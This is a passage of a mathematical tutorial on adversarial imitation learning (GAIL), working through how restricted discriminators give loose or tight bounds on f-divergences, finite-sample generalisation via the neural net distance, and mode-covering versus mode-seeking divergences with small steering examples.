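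This is zero at $b=0$ and negative everywhere else. A slope of 1 gives −0.066. A non-zero constant $a$ doesn't help, as the general proof below shows. The bound is therefore 0, and the gap is the whole 0.275. A good discriminator needs a high logit for both turns and a low one in between, but a line that rises towards the right falls towards the left by the same amount.

The bound is zero for every learner that steers left and right equally often, including one that always drives into the tree, for which the JS divergence is 0.526. Any reward that penalises crashes would distinguish that learner from the expert.

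Adding $x^2$ as a second feature closes the gap. The logit $-\log 8 + (\log 36)\,x^2$ is −2.079 for the tree and 1.504 for either turn. These values match the log density ratios in the table, so the discriminator equals $D^{\ast}$ and scores 0.275. The constant and two weights can produce any three logits, so this class is unrestricted on three actions and the bound is tight for every learner. With five steering angles, a quadratic logit would generally leave a gap.

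### A zero bound means equal feature averages

GAIL's bound is zero for the steering learner because its average steering is 0, the same as the expert's. In general, for a linear logit, the bound is zero exactly when $\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi] = \mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi]$.

To prove it, consider $B$ as a function of the constant $a$ and the weights $w$. The functions $\log D$ and $\log(1-D)$ are concave in the logit, and the logit is linear in $a$ and $w$, so $B$ is concave in them. When they are all zero, $D$ is 1/2 everywhere and $B = 0$. At that point the derivative with respect to $a$ is $\tfrac14 - \tfrac14 = 0$, and the gradient with respect to $w$ is

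$$\nabla_w B = \tfrac14\big(\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi]\big).$$

If the feature averages agree, the gradient is zero, which is where a concave function reaches its maximum, so the bound is 0. If the averages differ, a small step along the gradient raises $B$ above 0. So with a linear logit, GAIL's classification loss has the same perfect solutions as Abbeel and Ng's feature matching.

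*LEACE* (2023) proves a broader version, for any number of classes and every convex loss. It edits a language model's internal state so that no linear classifier can recover an attribute such as gender, so a zero bound is the goal there. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every data point with its class average never increases a linear classifier's loss. If the class averages coincide, the replaced points are all identical, so no linear classifier can do better than a constant prediction.

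A linear rule can separate the two policies well even when the bound is zero. Suppose that the expert produces $x = 1$ with probability 0.9 and $x = -9$ with probability 0.1, and that the learner always produces 0. Both averages are 0, so the bound is 0, but the rule "expert if $x$ is above 1/2" is right 95% of the time on an equal mix. Minimising the logistic loss does not give that rule, because a logit that slopes towards the expert at 1 would strongly favour the learner at $-9$, and the penalty there outweighs the gains at 1. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same distinction for a ranking measure, the chance that a score places a random member of one class above a random member of the other. When the class averages are equal, some linear scores can still rank well, but a logistic classifier fitted to its optimum gives every point the same score.

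When the averages differ slightly, the bound is slightly positive. For one feature, expanding $B$ to second order gives

$$\text{bound} \approx \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_P[x]-\mathbb{E}_Q[x]\big)^2}{8\,\mathrm{Var}_M(x)},$$

where the variance is under the equal mixture $M$. If the learner's probabilities are (0.05, 0.80, 0.15), its average steering is 0.10 and the bound is about 0.002, while JS is 0.286. The best logit falls from left to right, so the reward favours left turns over right turns. It offers no reason to avoid the tree as such, because going straight always earns a reward between those of the two turns.

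The rule extends to other divergences. Liu, Bousquet and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning*, consider discriminators in which the function $T$ of the variational bound is itself linear in the features. They prove that the bound is zero exactly when the feature averages agree, whichever $f$ is used, under mild smoothness conditions. Their argument splits the objective in two:

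$$\mathbb{E}_P[T] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f^{\ast}(T)] = \big(\mathbb{E}_P[T] - \mathbb{E}_Q[T]\big) - \mathbb{E}_Q\big[f^{\ast}(T) - T\big].$$

The last term is a nonnegative penalty that is zero when $T$ equals one particular constant. Near that constant, changing the weights increases the penalty only to second order. A difference in feature averages produces a first-order gain, which exceeds the penalty for small enough changes.

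Liu and colleagues extend this to neural networks by treating the last layer as a linear discriminator whose features are the outputs of the layers before it. The bound is then zero only if the averages of those features agree under both distributions for every setting of the earlier weights. The proof for linear logits extends to GAIL's network in the same way. Training against a network therefore also matches averages, but of a very large set of features that the network can adjust during training.

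A recent imitation method, PARED, uses a discriminator between these two extremes. Its logit is a weighted sum of selected features, their squares and their pairwise products. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that the chance-level discriminator is optimal exactly when each of these terms has the same average under both distributions, which is a weaker condition than the full distributions being equal. With ten selected features, there are 65 averages to match. Adding higher powers may not be enough either, because different distributions can agree on every moment, as Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues note in *(f,Γ)-Divergences* (2020), although this can't happen if the features have a bounded range.

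### The restricted f-divergence theorem

A zero bound is a special case. Liu and Chaudhuri found what the bound measures when it is positive. Their theorem requires a class $\mathcal{T}$ of bounded functions with two properties. The class must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member, and adding a constant to a member must give another member. Then

$$\sup_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\big(\mathbb{E}_P[T]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f^{\ast}(T)]\big) = \inf_{P'}\Big\{ D_f(P',Q) + \sup_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\big(\mathbb{E}_P[T]-\mathbb{E}_{P'}[T]\big)\Big\}.$$

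The left-hand side is the variational bound, or restricted f-divergence. On the right, inf is the greatest lower bound over all probability distributions $P'$. The second term on the right is the IPM between $P$ and $P'$, which can change when they are swapped if the class doesn't contain the negative of every function in it.

The proof has four steps:

1. Because the class is closed under adding constants, we can optimise the constant separately. The objective becomes $\mathbb{E}_P[T] - R(T)$, with $R(T) = \inf_b \{\mathbb{E}_Q[f^{\ast}(T+b)] - b\}$.
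2. By convex duality, $R(T)$ equals the supremum of $\mathbb{E}_{P'}[T] - D_f(P',Q)$ over all distributions $P'$.
3. Substituting this gives a game, in which $T$ maximises and $P'$ minimises $\mathbb{E}_P[T] - \mathbb{E}_{P'}[T] + D_f(P',Q)$.
4. This expression is linear in $T$ and convex in $P'$, and the class is convex, so a minimax theorem allows the two optimisations to change places. Maximising over $T$ first gives the right-hand side.

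The formula minimises the sum of two terms over an intermediate distribution $P'$. The first is the full f-divergence between $P'$ and the learner $Q$, $D_f(P',Q)$. The second is the IPM between the expert $P$ and $P'$, which measures only the differences that functions in the class can detect. Setting $P' = P$ makes the second term zero and gives the familiar upper limit, $D_f(P,Q)$. Setting $P' = Q$ makes the first term zero, so the bound is also at most the IPM between expert and learner. Birrell and colleagues prove a closely related version in which the constant is a separate parameter, so the class need not be closed under adding constants. They also show, under further conditions, that some $P'$ attains the minimum whenever the bound is finite, and that this $P'$ is unique if $f$ is strictly convex.

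For a linear class with unbounded weights, the second leg is free if $P'$ has the expert's feature averages and infinitely expensive otherwise. The bound becomes

$$\inf\big\{D_f(P',Q) \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{P'}[\varphi]=\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi]\big\}.$$

The bound is the divergence from the learner $Q$ to the nearest distribution $P'$ with the expert's feature averages. In the steering example with feature $x$, the learner has the same average as the expert, so $P' = Q$ and the bound is zero.

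Liu and Chaudhuri apply the theorem to two classical ways of fitting a model to data. Maximum likelihood minimises KL$(P,Q)$, where $P$ is the distribution of the recorded data. The method of moments is feature matching between the data and the model. If the weights of a linear discriminator have a Euclidean length of at most $R$, the KL bound is

$$\inf_{P'}\Big\{ R\,\big\lVert \mathbb{E}_P[\varphi]-\mathbb{E}_{P'}[\varphi]\big\rVert_2 + \mathrm{KL}(P',Q)\Big\}.$$

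They call this a combination of the two methods, since the first term is a moment distance and the second a KL divergence. When $R$ is very small, the bound is approximately $R$ times the distance between the feature averages of $P$ and $Q$, so it ranks learners as the method of moments does. As $R$ grows, the feature averages of $P'$ have to match the expert's more closely, and the KL term measures how much the learner would have to change to match them.

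The combination matters only if the learner cannot match the expert's feature averages, because otherwise both the bound and the moment distance can reach zero. Suppose the steering policy has only three possible settings, none with an average of exactly 0, and the discriminator has the single feature $x$ and unbounded weights.

| Learner (left, tree, right) | Distance between averages | KL$(P,Q)$ | Linear KL bound |
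|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08, 0.80, 0.12 | 0.04 | 1.164 | 0.004 |
| 0.05, 0.80, 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.275 | 0.027 |
| 0.35, 0.10, 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

The three criteria rank the learners in three different orders. The best under maximum likelihood is the last learner, which rarely hits the tree, while the best under both the method of moments and the KL bound is the first, which hits it 80% of the time. Like maximum likelihood, the bound ranks the last learner above the one before it. Although the last learner's average is further from the expert's, its actions are more spread out, so a mild reweighting is enough to correct it.

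### The exact gap for KL

For KL the intermediate distribution has an explicit form. The best function is $1+\log(p/q)$, so take $T = 1 + a + w\cdot\varphi$, which makes the estimated log density ratio linear in the features. The conjugate is $e^{t-1}$, and the objective is

$$1 + a + w\cdot\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi] - e^{a}\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{w\cdot\varphi}\big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $a = -\log Z(w)$, where $Z(w) = \mathbb{E}_Q[e^{w\cdot\varphi}]$. Substituting this back gives $w\cdot\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi] - \log Z(w)$. In practice the discriminator can learn the normalising constant along with the weights.

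Now multiply the learner's probabilities by $e^{w\cdot\varphi(x)}$ and divide by $Z(w)$, so that they sum to one again:

$$p_w(x) = \frac{q(x)\,e^{w\cdot\varphi(x)}}{Z(w)}.$$

As $w$ varies, these distributions $P_w$ form an exponential family that contains the learner itself, at $w=0$. The remaining objective is the average of $\log(p_w/q)$ under $P$. Subtracting it from the true divergence gives

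$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q) - \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\log\frac{p_w}{q}\right] = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\log\frac{p}{p_w}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(P,P_w).$$

The best weights minimise this difference. If $P^{\ast}$ is the member of the family that they produce, the gap is exactly KL$(P,P^{\ast})$. Banzato, Drton and colleagues (2025), in *Existence of Direct Density Ratio Estimators*, use the same identity to estimate density ratios from two samples. Their gradient condition shows that $P^{\ast}$ has the expert's feature averages. Since $\log(p^{\ast}/q)$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of features, its average is then the same under $P$ as under $P^{\ast}$, and so

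$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(P,P^{\ast})}_{\text{gap}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(P^{\ast},Q)}_{\text{bound}}.$$

The same equation holds with $P$ replaced by any $P'$ that has the expert's feature averages, so no such $P'$ is closer to the learner than $P^{\ast}$, which agrees with Liu and Chaudhuri's theorem. In the original steering example $P^{\ast} = Q$, so the bound is 0 and the gap is the full KL divergence, 1.146.

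The same feature does much better with a lopsided expert. Let the expert play (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and the learner choose uniformly. The expert's average steering is 0.6, and $P^{\ast}$ must have this average too. With $r = e^{w}$, the condition is

$$\frac{r - 1/r}{r + 1 + 1/r} = 0.6, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r^2 - 1.5\,r - 4 = 0.$$

The positive solution is $r = 2.886$, so $w = 1.060$, $Z = 1.411$ and $P^{\ast} = (0.082, 0.236, 0.682)$. The results are:

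- truth: KL$(P,Q) = 0.297$
- bound: $0.6 \times 1.060 - \log 1.411 = 0.292$
- gap: KL$(P,P^{\ast}) = 0.005$

The discriminator misses less than 2% of the divergence here, compared with all of it in the steering example. The difference comes from the shape of the log density ratio, which rises steadily from left to right for this expert, so a straight line approximates it well.

Arbel, Zhou and Gretton (2020), in *Generalized Energy Based Models*, make practical use of $P^{\ast}$ by training an image generator against a discriminator of this kind, then using the discriminator to reweight the generator's images. If the divergence is finite and the discriminator is optimal, the KL divergence from the data to the reweighted model equals the gap, whereas for the generator alone it equals the gap plus the bound. In imitation learning, $P^{\ast}$ is usually only a reference point, because the environment's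 dynamics may not allow any policy to produce it.

This split is special to KL. *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* (2026) compares two distributions in such a family, the one whose feature averages match the target's and the one with the smallest divergence from the target. The two always coincide for KL, but generally differ for reverse KL and the Hellinger divergence, another f-divergence.

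The function that has to be linear also depends on the divergence. Two Gaussians with the same variance have a log density ratio that is linear in $x$, so for them the KL bound above is tight. *A Spectral Framework for Closed-Form Relative Density Estimation* (2026) takes $T$ linear in the features for a family of divergences whose best function is

$$\frac{u-1}{\rho u + 1 - \rho}, \qquad u = \frac{p}{q},$$

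where $\rho$ is a fixed number. With $x$ as the only feature, its bound is strictly below the true divergence for Gaussians, apart from degenerate cases.

These formulas use exact averages. With a finite sample from the learner, the best weights may not exist. Banzato and colleagues show that they exist if and only if the expert's average features lie strictly inside the convex hull of the learner's sampled features. If the average lies on the edge of the hull, the estimate approaches a finite limit without reaching it. If it lies outside, the estimate grows without limit. Suppose the uniform learner above acts five times and by chance never steers right, which happens 13% of the time. Its sampled values are then at most 0 while the expert's average is 0.6, so the estimated bound is infinite, although the true divergence is 0.297. A large enough penalty on the weights can prevent this. But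 with many features the expert's average is very likely to fall outside the hull, and Banzato and colleagues found that the penalties studied in theory can be too small. GAIL's loss does not have this problem, because its score never exceeds $\log 2$.

### Why the theorem does not cover GAIL's loss

The restricted f-divergence theorem does not apply to GAIL with a linear logit, because neither of its conditions holds. The theorem concerns the function $T$, which for GAIL is $\tfrac12\log(2D)$, and this function is not linear when the logit is linear.

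The class of functions $T$ is not convex. For example, averaging $T$ for two steering discriminators with logits $2x$ and $-2x$ gives the $T$ of a discriminator whose output is the geometric mean of theirs, which is 0.5 for the tree and 0.324 for either turn. No linear logit can produce these outputs, because a linear logit that is equal at left and right must be constant. Adding a constant to $T$ also leads outside the class, because it multiplies $D$ by a fixed factor and can push $D$ above 1. Farnia and Tse (2018), in *A Convex Duality Framework for GANs*, prove a similar theorem and state the extra condition that, for a discriminator with a logistic output, the class must also be convex after the transformation.

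Ignoring this condition gives wrong numbers. For the lopsided expert and the uniform learner, JS is 0.0748. The smallest JS divergence between the learner and any distribution with an average of 0.6 is 0.0747, so applying the theorem would give a gap of about 0.0001. The best linear logit scores 0.0732, so the true gap is 0.0016, more than ten times as large.

A different formula does hold for linear logits. Li, Schwing and colleagues (2017), in *Dualing GANs*, derive it for a discriminator with a penalty on large weights. As the penalty shrinks to zero, their result becomes

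$$\text{bound} = \log 2 - \max_{u,v}\Big\{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_P[H(u)] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_Q[H(v)]\Big\}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_P[u\,\varphi] = \mathbb{E}_Q[v\,\varphi],$$

where $H(u) = -u\log u - (1-u)\log(1-u)$ is the entropy of a coin with probability $u$, and $\varphi$ now includes a constant feature. The functions $u(x)$ and $v(x)$ assign each expert pair and each learner pair a weight between 0 and 1. The entropies favour weights near 1/2, while the constraint requires the weighted feature averages to agree.

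At the optimum, each expert pair has weight $1-D$ and each learner pair has weight $D$, so the pairs that the discriminator classifies worst get the most weight. In the lopsided expert example, the weights for left, straight and right are 0.795, 0.582 and 0.334 for expert pairs, and 0.205, 0.418 and 0.666 for learner pairs. If the ordinary feature averages agree, weights of 1/2 everywhere satisfy the constraint, both entropies reach their maximum of $\log 2$, and the bound is zero.

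## Networks of limited size, which cannot tell a distribution from a sample of it

The formulas so far use exact averages under $P$ and $Q$. In training, both averages are estimated from samples, so a discriminator can be too powerful as well as too weak. Suppose states and actions are continuous, and we draw $m$ state-action pairs from the expert and $m$ from the learner. With probability one, the two samples have no pair in common. An unrestricted discriminator can therefore output 1 on every expert pair and 0 on every learner pair, which gives it the maximum score of $\log 2$ even if the learner's policy is identical to the expert's.

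*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora et al., 2017) proves that two samples from the same Gaussian distribution can have a large JS divergence, and that blurring the samples with noise hardly reduces it. In high dimensions, random points from this Gaussian almost always lie far apart, so small clouds of noise around them barely overlap. Unless the noise is large, the JS divergence between the blurred samples stays above $\log 2 - 1/m$, where $m$ is the number of points in each sample. The Wasserstein distance, an IPM over all functions with a slope of at most one, has the same problem: it is at least 1.1 between the two original samples, although the distance between the distributions they come from is zero.

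The opposite error is also possible. A learner that only repeats the recorded expert pairs has a JS divergence of zero from the recordings but $\log 2$ from the expert's continuous distribution.

A restricted discriminator cannot pick out individual pairs. If both samples contain $m$ pairs from the same distribution, the earlier approximation for nearly equal averages gives a bound of about $1/(4m)$ on average for a linear logit with one feature. With 1,000 pairs in each sample, this bound is about 0.00025, while an unrestricted discriminator gives 0.693.

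### The neural net distance

A distance generalises, in the terminology of Arora and colleagues, if its value on samples is close to its true value with high probability. JS does not generalise in this sense. They replace it with the neural net distance, an IPM whose functions are the discriminator networks in a class $\mathcal{D}$:

$$d_{\mathcal{D}}(P,Q) = \sup_{D\in\mathcal{D}} \big|\,\mathbb{E}_P[D]-\mathbb{E}_Q[D]\,\big|.$$

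A more general version applies a concave function $\phi$ to the discriminator's output:

$$d_{\mathcal{D},\phi}(P,Q) = \sup_{D\in\mathcal{D}} \big( \mathbb{E}_P[\phi(D)]+\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi(1-D)] \big) - 2\phi(\tfrac12).$$

With $\phi=\log$, this is exactly twice GAIL's variational bound. Their theorem requires $\phi$ to stay between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ and to have a bounded slope. The logarithm violates both conditions near zero, so they suggest a version that levels off there. GAIL's network can also meet the conditions without changing the loss. Its last hidden units output values between $-1$ and $1$, so limiting the final weights keeps the logit bounded and $D$ away from 0 and 1.

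Let $n$ be the number of parameters in the network, $L$ a limit on how fast its output changes with them, and $L_\phi$ the largest slope of $\phi$. Write $\hat P$ and $\hat Q$ for the distributions that give equal weight to each of $m$ sampled pairs. For some constant $c$, a sample size of

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{c\,n\,\Delta^2\log(L L_\phi n/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

ensures that $d_{\mathcal{D},\phi}(\hat P,\hat Q)$ is within $\epsilon$ of $d_{\mathcal{D},\phi}(P,Q)$, with probability at least $1-e^{-n}$. The dimension of the data matters only through the network.

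The same inequality also limits what the discriminator can detect. A learner's occupancy measure could equal the sample $\hat P$, which is itself a distribution. Corollary 3.2 in the paper bounds the distance between $P$ and $\hat P$ by $\epsilon$ for the same $m$. A network with $n$ parameters therefore cannot separate the expert by more than $\epsilon$ from a learner that visits only about $n/\epsilon^2$ different state-action pairs. If the expert's distribution is continuous, the JS divergence between the two is $\log 2$, and the lower bound misses almost all of it. Giving the discriminator more samples doesn't help, because the limit comes from the network's size.

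### Why the number of parameters sets the limit

The proof counts how many meaningfully different discriminators the network can represent.

1. Take one fixed discriminator. By a standard inequality for averages of independent samples, its average of $\phi(D)$ on $m$ pairs misses the true average by more than $\epsilon/4$ with probability at most $2e^{-m\epsilon^2/(32\Delta^2)}$.
2. Cover the parameter space with a finite set of points, so that every possible setting of the weights is within $\epsilon/(8LL_\phi)$ of one of them. In $n$ dimensions, the logarithm of the number of points is roughly $n\log(LL_\phi n/\epsilon)$. The chance that any of these discriminators has a large error is at most their number times the probability in step 1. The sample size in the theorem is large enough to make this product tiny.
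3. For any other discriminator, move to the nearest point in the cover. The move changes $\phi(D)$ by at most $\epsilon/8$ at every pair, so it changes the true average and the sample average by at most $\epsilon/8$ each. The total error is at most $\epsilon/4+\epsilon/8+\epsilon/8=\epsilon/2$.

The same argument for $Q$ adds another $\epsilon/2$. Unrestricted discriminators have no finite cover of this kind, since their value at each pair can vary independently of the others.

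The rate of $n/\epsilon^2$ holds for every $P$ and $Q$, but it can be pessimistic. For a linear logit with $k$ features and two samples from the same distribution, the measured bound is about $k/(4m)$ when $m$ is large, so it falls as $1/m$ rather than $1/\sqrt m$.

### A network the size of GAIL's

On the Hopper task of Ho and Ermon, a state has 11 numbers and an action has 3, so GAIL's discriminator has 14 inputs and 11,701 parameters. On HalfCheetah and Walker it has 12,601. For 12,000 parameters and $\epsilon=0.1$,

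$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2} = \frac{12{,}000}{0.01} = 1.2\text{ million}.$$

This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it ignores the theorem's constants and logarithms. The logarithm of $n/\epsilon$ alone is about 12.

If a learner only ever produces the 1.2 million pairs, the calculation suggests that GAIL's best score could be at most 0.05 (half of $\epsilon$), even though the learner's JS divergence from the expert is 0.693.

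If we treat the expert pairs as training data, Ho and Ermon had far too few for the guarantee. They used 200 to 1,250 on these tasks, roughly a thousand to six thousand times fewer than it requires. The theorem also assumes independent samples, but successive pairs in a trajectory depend on one another. The learner's samples are less of a problem, since GAIL collected 50,000 new pairs in each of 500 iterations. Arora and colleagues show that the guarantee covers all the learners that appear during training, as long as the logarithm of their number is at most $n$, and for 500 learners this logarithm is about 6.

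A sample size large enough for a guarantee may be much larger than necessary in practice. With 200 expert pairs on Hopper, GAIL scored 3,614, slightly above the expert's 3,571. The theorem doesn't guarantee success at that sample size, but the result is consistent with it.

### Evidence from image generators

Corollary 3.2 shows that learners with a small repertoire can obtain a low score, but not that training produces them. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for such learners among GANs that generate images. They used the birthday paradox, which is that among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although a year has 365 days. Similarly, if a generator can produce $N$ equally likely images, a batch of about $\sqrt N$ will often contain a duplicate. They drew batches of generated faces, selected the 20 most similar pairs in each by computer,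 and checked them by eye for duplicates.

Batches of about 400 faces from DCGAN, a standard GAN of the time, contained a duplicate at least half the time, which suggests fewer than $400^2 = 160{,}000$ distinct faces. The training set had more than 200,000. With another method, ALI, duplicates were this common only in batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million distinct faces. The duplicated faces did not closely resemble any training image, so the generators had not simply memorised the data.

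Arora and Zhang also varied the size of DCGAN's discriminator. The estimated number of faces grew nearly in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. This agrees with the $n/\epsilon^2$ estimate, although they describe the experiment as crude. The test can also underestimate diversity, because a generator that produces one image 10% of the time and is otherwise very diverse would still yield duplicates.

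The learner's limitations may rule out some of the bad solutions. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) proposes discriminator classes designed for a particular class of generators. Within that class, a small IPM implies a small Wasserstein distance, so the generator cannot have dropped a significant part of the data. This is compatible with Corollary 3.2 if the generators cannot produce an arbitrary set of isolated points. Imitation learning has similar restrictions. A policy that adds random noise to its actions spreads its visits over a continuous range, and no policy can visit state-action pairs that the dynamics make unreachable. But noise alone doesn't guarantee diversity, because narrow clouds around a million points can be nearly as far from the expert in JS divergence as the points themselves.

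### When a zero bound implies a match

Under Corollary 3.2, a bad match can get a low score, but not necessarily a score of zero. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) calls a discriminator class discriminative if a score of zero implies $P=Q$. The linear logit in the steering example is not discriminative, because a learner that always drives into the tree gets a score of zero.

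For a network, a zero bound means that the last layer's features have the same averages under $P$ and $Q$ for every setting of the earlier weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that this forces $P=Q$ if weighted sums of those features can come arbitrarily close to any bounded continuous function. If each feature has the same average under both distributions, so does every weighted sum of features, and therefore so does every bounded continuous function, which is enough to make the distributions equal.

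Even a very small network can satisfy the condition, because it concerns sums of features from networks with different weights. A single unit $\tanh(w\cdot x+b)$ is enough if $w$ and $b$ can take any value. Sums of such units are networks with one hidden layer of any width, which can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region. GAIL's larger network also satisfies the condition on such a region if its weights are unlimited.

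Tanh units keep this property even when their weights have a fixed limit, although Zhang and colleagues write that they lose it. Differences between units with slightly different weights can approximate any power of the inputs, and sums of powers can approximate any continuous function. But the coefficients in these sums may be enormous, so very different distributions can have a score barely above zero.

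Being discriminative is a much weaker property than having a tight bound. The steering example, where JS is 0.275, shows the difference.

| Logit | Zero bound only if $P=Q$? | Bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+bx$ | no | 0 | 0.275 |
| $a+v\tanh(bx+c)$ | yes | 0.082 | 0.193 |
| $a+bx+cx^2$ | yes | 0.275 | 0 |

With one tanh unit, the logit either rises or falls from left to right, so it cannot be high for both turns and low for the tree. At best it separates right turns from the other two actions or, by symmetry, left turns from the other two. The bound of 0.082 is the JS divergence between turning right 45% of the time, as the expert does, and 10% of the time, as the learner does. This is enough to distinguish the learner from the expert, but it misses 70% of the divergence.

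A small positive neural net distance guarantees much less in high dimensions. Zhang and colleagues compare the neural net distance for a single unit, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, with a stronger IPM over all functions whose absolute values and slopes are at most one. In $k$ dimensions, if the neural net distance is $\epsilon$, the stronger distance is at most about $\epsilon^{2/(k+3)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. For Hopper's 14 dimensions, a neural net distance of 0.01 would guarantee only that the stronger distance is below about 0.58. Larger networks give stronger distances, so they can be useful even though a single unit is already discriminative.

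A better guarantee is available when the log density ratio is itself a weighted sum of discriminators plus a constant. If the absolute values of the weights sum to $\Lambda$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q,P) \;\le\; \Lambda\, d_{\mathcal{D}}(P,Q).$$

The left-hand side equals the average of $\log(p/q)$ under $P$ minus its average under $Q$, and each discriminator in the sum can contribute at most its weight times the distance. In the steering example, the log density ratio is a constant plus $3.58\,x^2$, and the average of $x^2$ is 0.9 for the expert and 0.2 for the learner. With $x^2$ as the only discriminator, the right-hand side is $3.58\times0.7=2.51$, exactly equal to the left-hand side. Here a low score guarantees a good match, but only under an assumption close to the one that makes the bound tight. If the expert is continuous and the learner has a finite repertoire, the log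 density ratio is infinite and the inequality gives no information.

### Finite data in imitation learning

Xu and colleagues apply the neural net distance to imitation learning. Their Lemma 2 assumes that every discriminator takes values between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, and that the expert and the learner each supply $m$ pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$d_{\mathcal{D}}(P,Q) \le \underbrace{\inf_{\pi\in\Pi} d_{\mathcal{D}}(\hat P,\hat Q_\pi)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{2\hat R_P+2\hat R_Q+12\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{m}}}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{\hat\epsilon}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

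The approximation term is the smallest sample distance that any policy in the class $\Pi$ can achieve. The optimisation term is how much the trained policy's sample distance exceeds that minimum.

The estimation term limits the difference between the sample distance and the true one. The quantities $\hat R_P$ and $\hat R_Q$ are Rademacher complexities, which measure how well the discriminator class can fit noise. Each is calculated by giving every sampled pair a random sign, finding the discriminator whose outputs best match the signs, and averaging how well they match over many assignments. An unrestricted discriminator can match any signs perfectly, so its complexity is $\Delta$ however large the sample. The right-hand side then exceeds $2\Delta$, the largest possible distance, so the lemma gives no useful bound. For a network with bounded weights, the complexity falls as the sample grows.

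The estimation term is large at the sample sizes of the GAIL experiments. With $\Delta=1$ and 95% confidence, its square-root part alone is 0.65 for 1,250 pairs and 1.63 for 200, on a scale with a maximum of 2. The lemma is also about a difference of averages rather than GAIL's classification loss, but Zhang and colleagues prove a very similar inequality for variational bounds on f-divergences.

Judged by the lemma alone, the best discriminator class would contain only constants, for which the distance is always zero. Xu and colleagues therefore add a condition that links the discriminators to the true reward, in order to obtain a useful guarantee. Chen and colleagues find a similar trade-off, in which the class must be simple enough for the sample distance to be reliable and diverse enough for a small distance to imply a good policy. Using fewer layers reduces the estimation term in theory,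 but Xu and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to GAIL's performance.

### Is a limited repertoire a failure?

Suppose an expert drives the same route thousands of times, never in quite the same way. A learner might have only a few hundred ways of driving it, each one a plausible expert drive. Any single drive would look normal, so an observer would notice the repetition only after comparing many drives, as in the birthday test.

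This learner may earn a return close to the expert's even when JS is at its maximum, $\log 2$. Suppose its occupancy measure consists of 1.2 million pairs drawn at random from the expert's, and take any reward function between $-1$ and 1 that does not depend on the draw. The learner's average reward per step will typically be within about 0.001 of the expert's, because the standard error of the average is at most $1/\sqrt{1{,}200{,}000}$. JS is $\log 2$ only because it also depends on differences that would not affect any ordinary reward, such as whether a steering angle is exactly one of those in the repertoire.

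The lack of variety is a failure when the task requires variety, for example when the learner plays the other drivers in a traffic simulation, or when an opponent can exploit predictable behaviour. The learner can also miss rare behaviour. If the expert brakes in an emergency once in ten million pairs, a random repertoire of 1.2 million pairs has an 89% chance of containing no such case. A richer discriminator would not solve this, because omitting behaviour this rare raises JS by only about $0.00000003$.

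A discriminator can, however, detect that the learner has left out a common behaviour if it has a feature for that behaviour. For example, if the expert overtakes on the left 30% of the time and the learner never does, a discriminator with a feature for the side of overtaking will detect the difference. The learner in Corollary 3.2 gets a low score because it keeps the average of every function the network can compute within $\epsilon$ of the expert's.

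## An expert who passes obstacles on both sides, and the choice of divergence

If a policy can match the expert exactly, every f-divergence has the same minimum, at $Q = P$, as Arenz and Neumann (2020) note in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*. But many policies can't match the expert exactly. For example, a robot's policy often draws its action from a Gaussian, which has a single peak. If the expert steers left around a tree half the time and right the other half, the expert's action distribution has two peaks. No Gaussian can match it, so the best available policy depends on which divergence is minimised.

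Ke and colleagues studied this case by replacing JS with other f-divergences. Their method, f-VIM (for variational imitation), keeps GAIL's training loop but uses the variational bound for any chosen $f$. The discriminator supplies the function $T$, and the policy's reward is $f^{\ast}(T(x))$. With JS, this is GAIL without the entropy bonus. The paper's formula for the JS case has a misprint, a minus sign instead of a plus before the learner's term, $\mathbb{E}_Q[\log(1-D)]$. With a minus, a discriminator could raise its score without limit by labelling every pair as the expert's.

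### Covering both modes or choosing one

KL is infinite if the learner never does something that the expert does, so minimising it tends to be mode-covering: the learner spreads over all the peaks (modes) of the expert's distribution. The learner may also cover the space between them, since KL has no comparable penalty for doing things the expert never does. Reverse KL is infinite when the learner does such things, but it penalises the learner only slightly for picking one peak and ignoring the other, which makes it mode-seeking.

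The simplest test in the paper has one state and three actions. The expert chooses $a$ and $b$ with equal probability and never chooses $c$, which represents the tree. The learner must pick one of three policies: A always chooses $a$, B always chooses $b$, and M chooses $a$ and $b$ with probability 0.28 each and $c$ with probability 0.44. These probabilities determine the divergences, which are the same for A and B.

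| Policy | KL | JS | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | infinite | 0.216 | 0.693 |
| M | 0.580 | 0.184 | infinite |

Minimising KL or JS selects M, which hits the tree 44% of the time, while minimising reverse KL selects A. M has the lower JS if it chooses $c$ less than half the time, and A does if M chooses $c$ more often. M has the lower KL as long as it has any chance of choosing $a$ and $b$, and A has the lower reverse KL unless M never chooses $c$.

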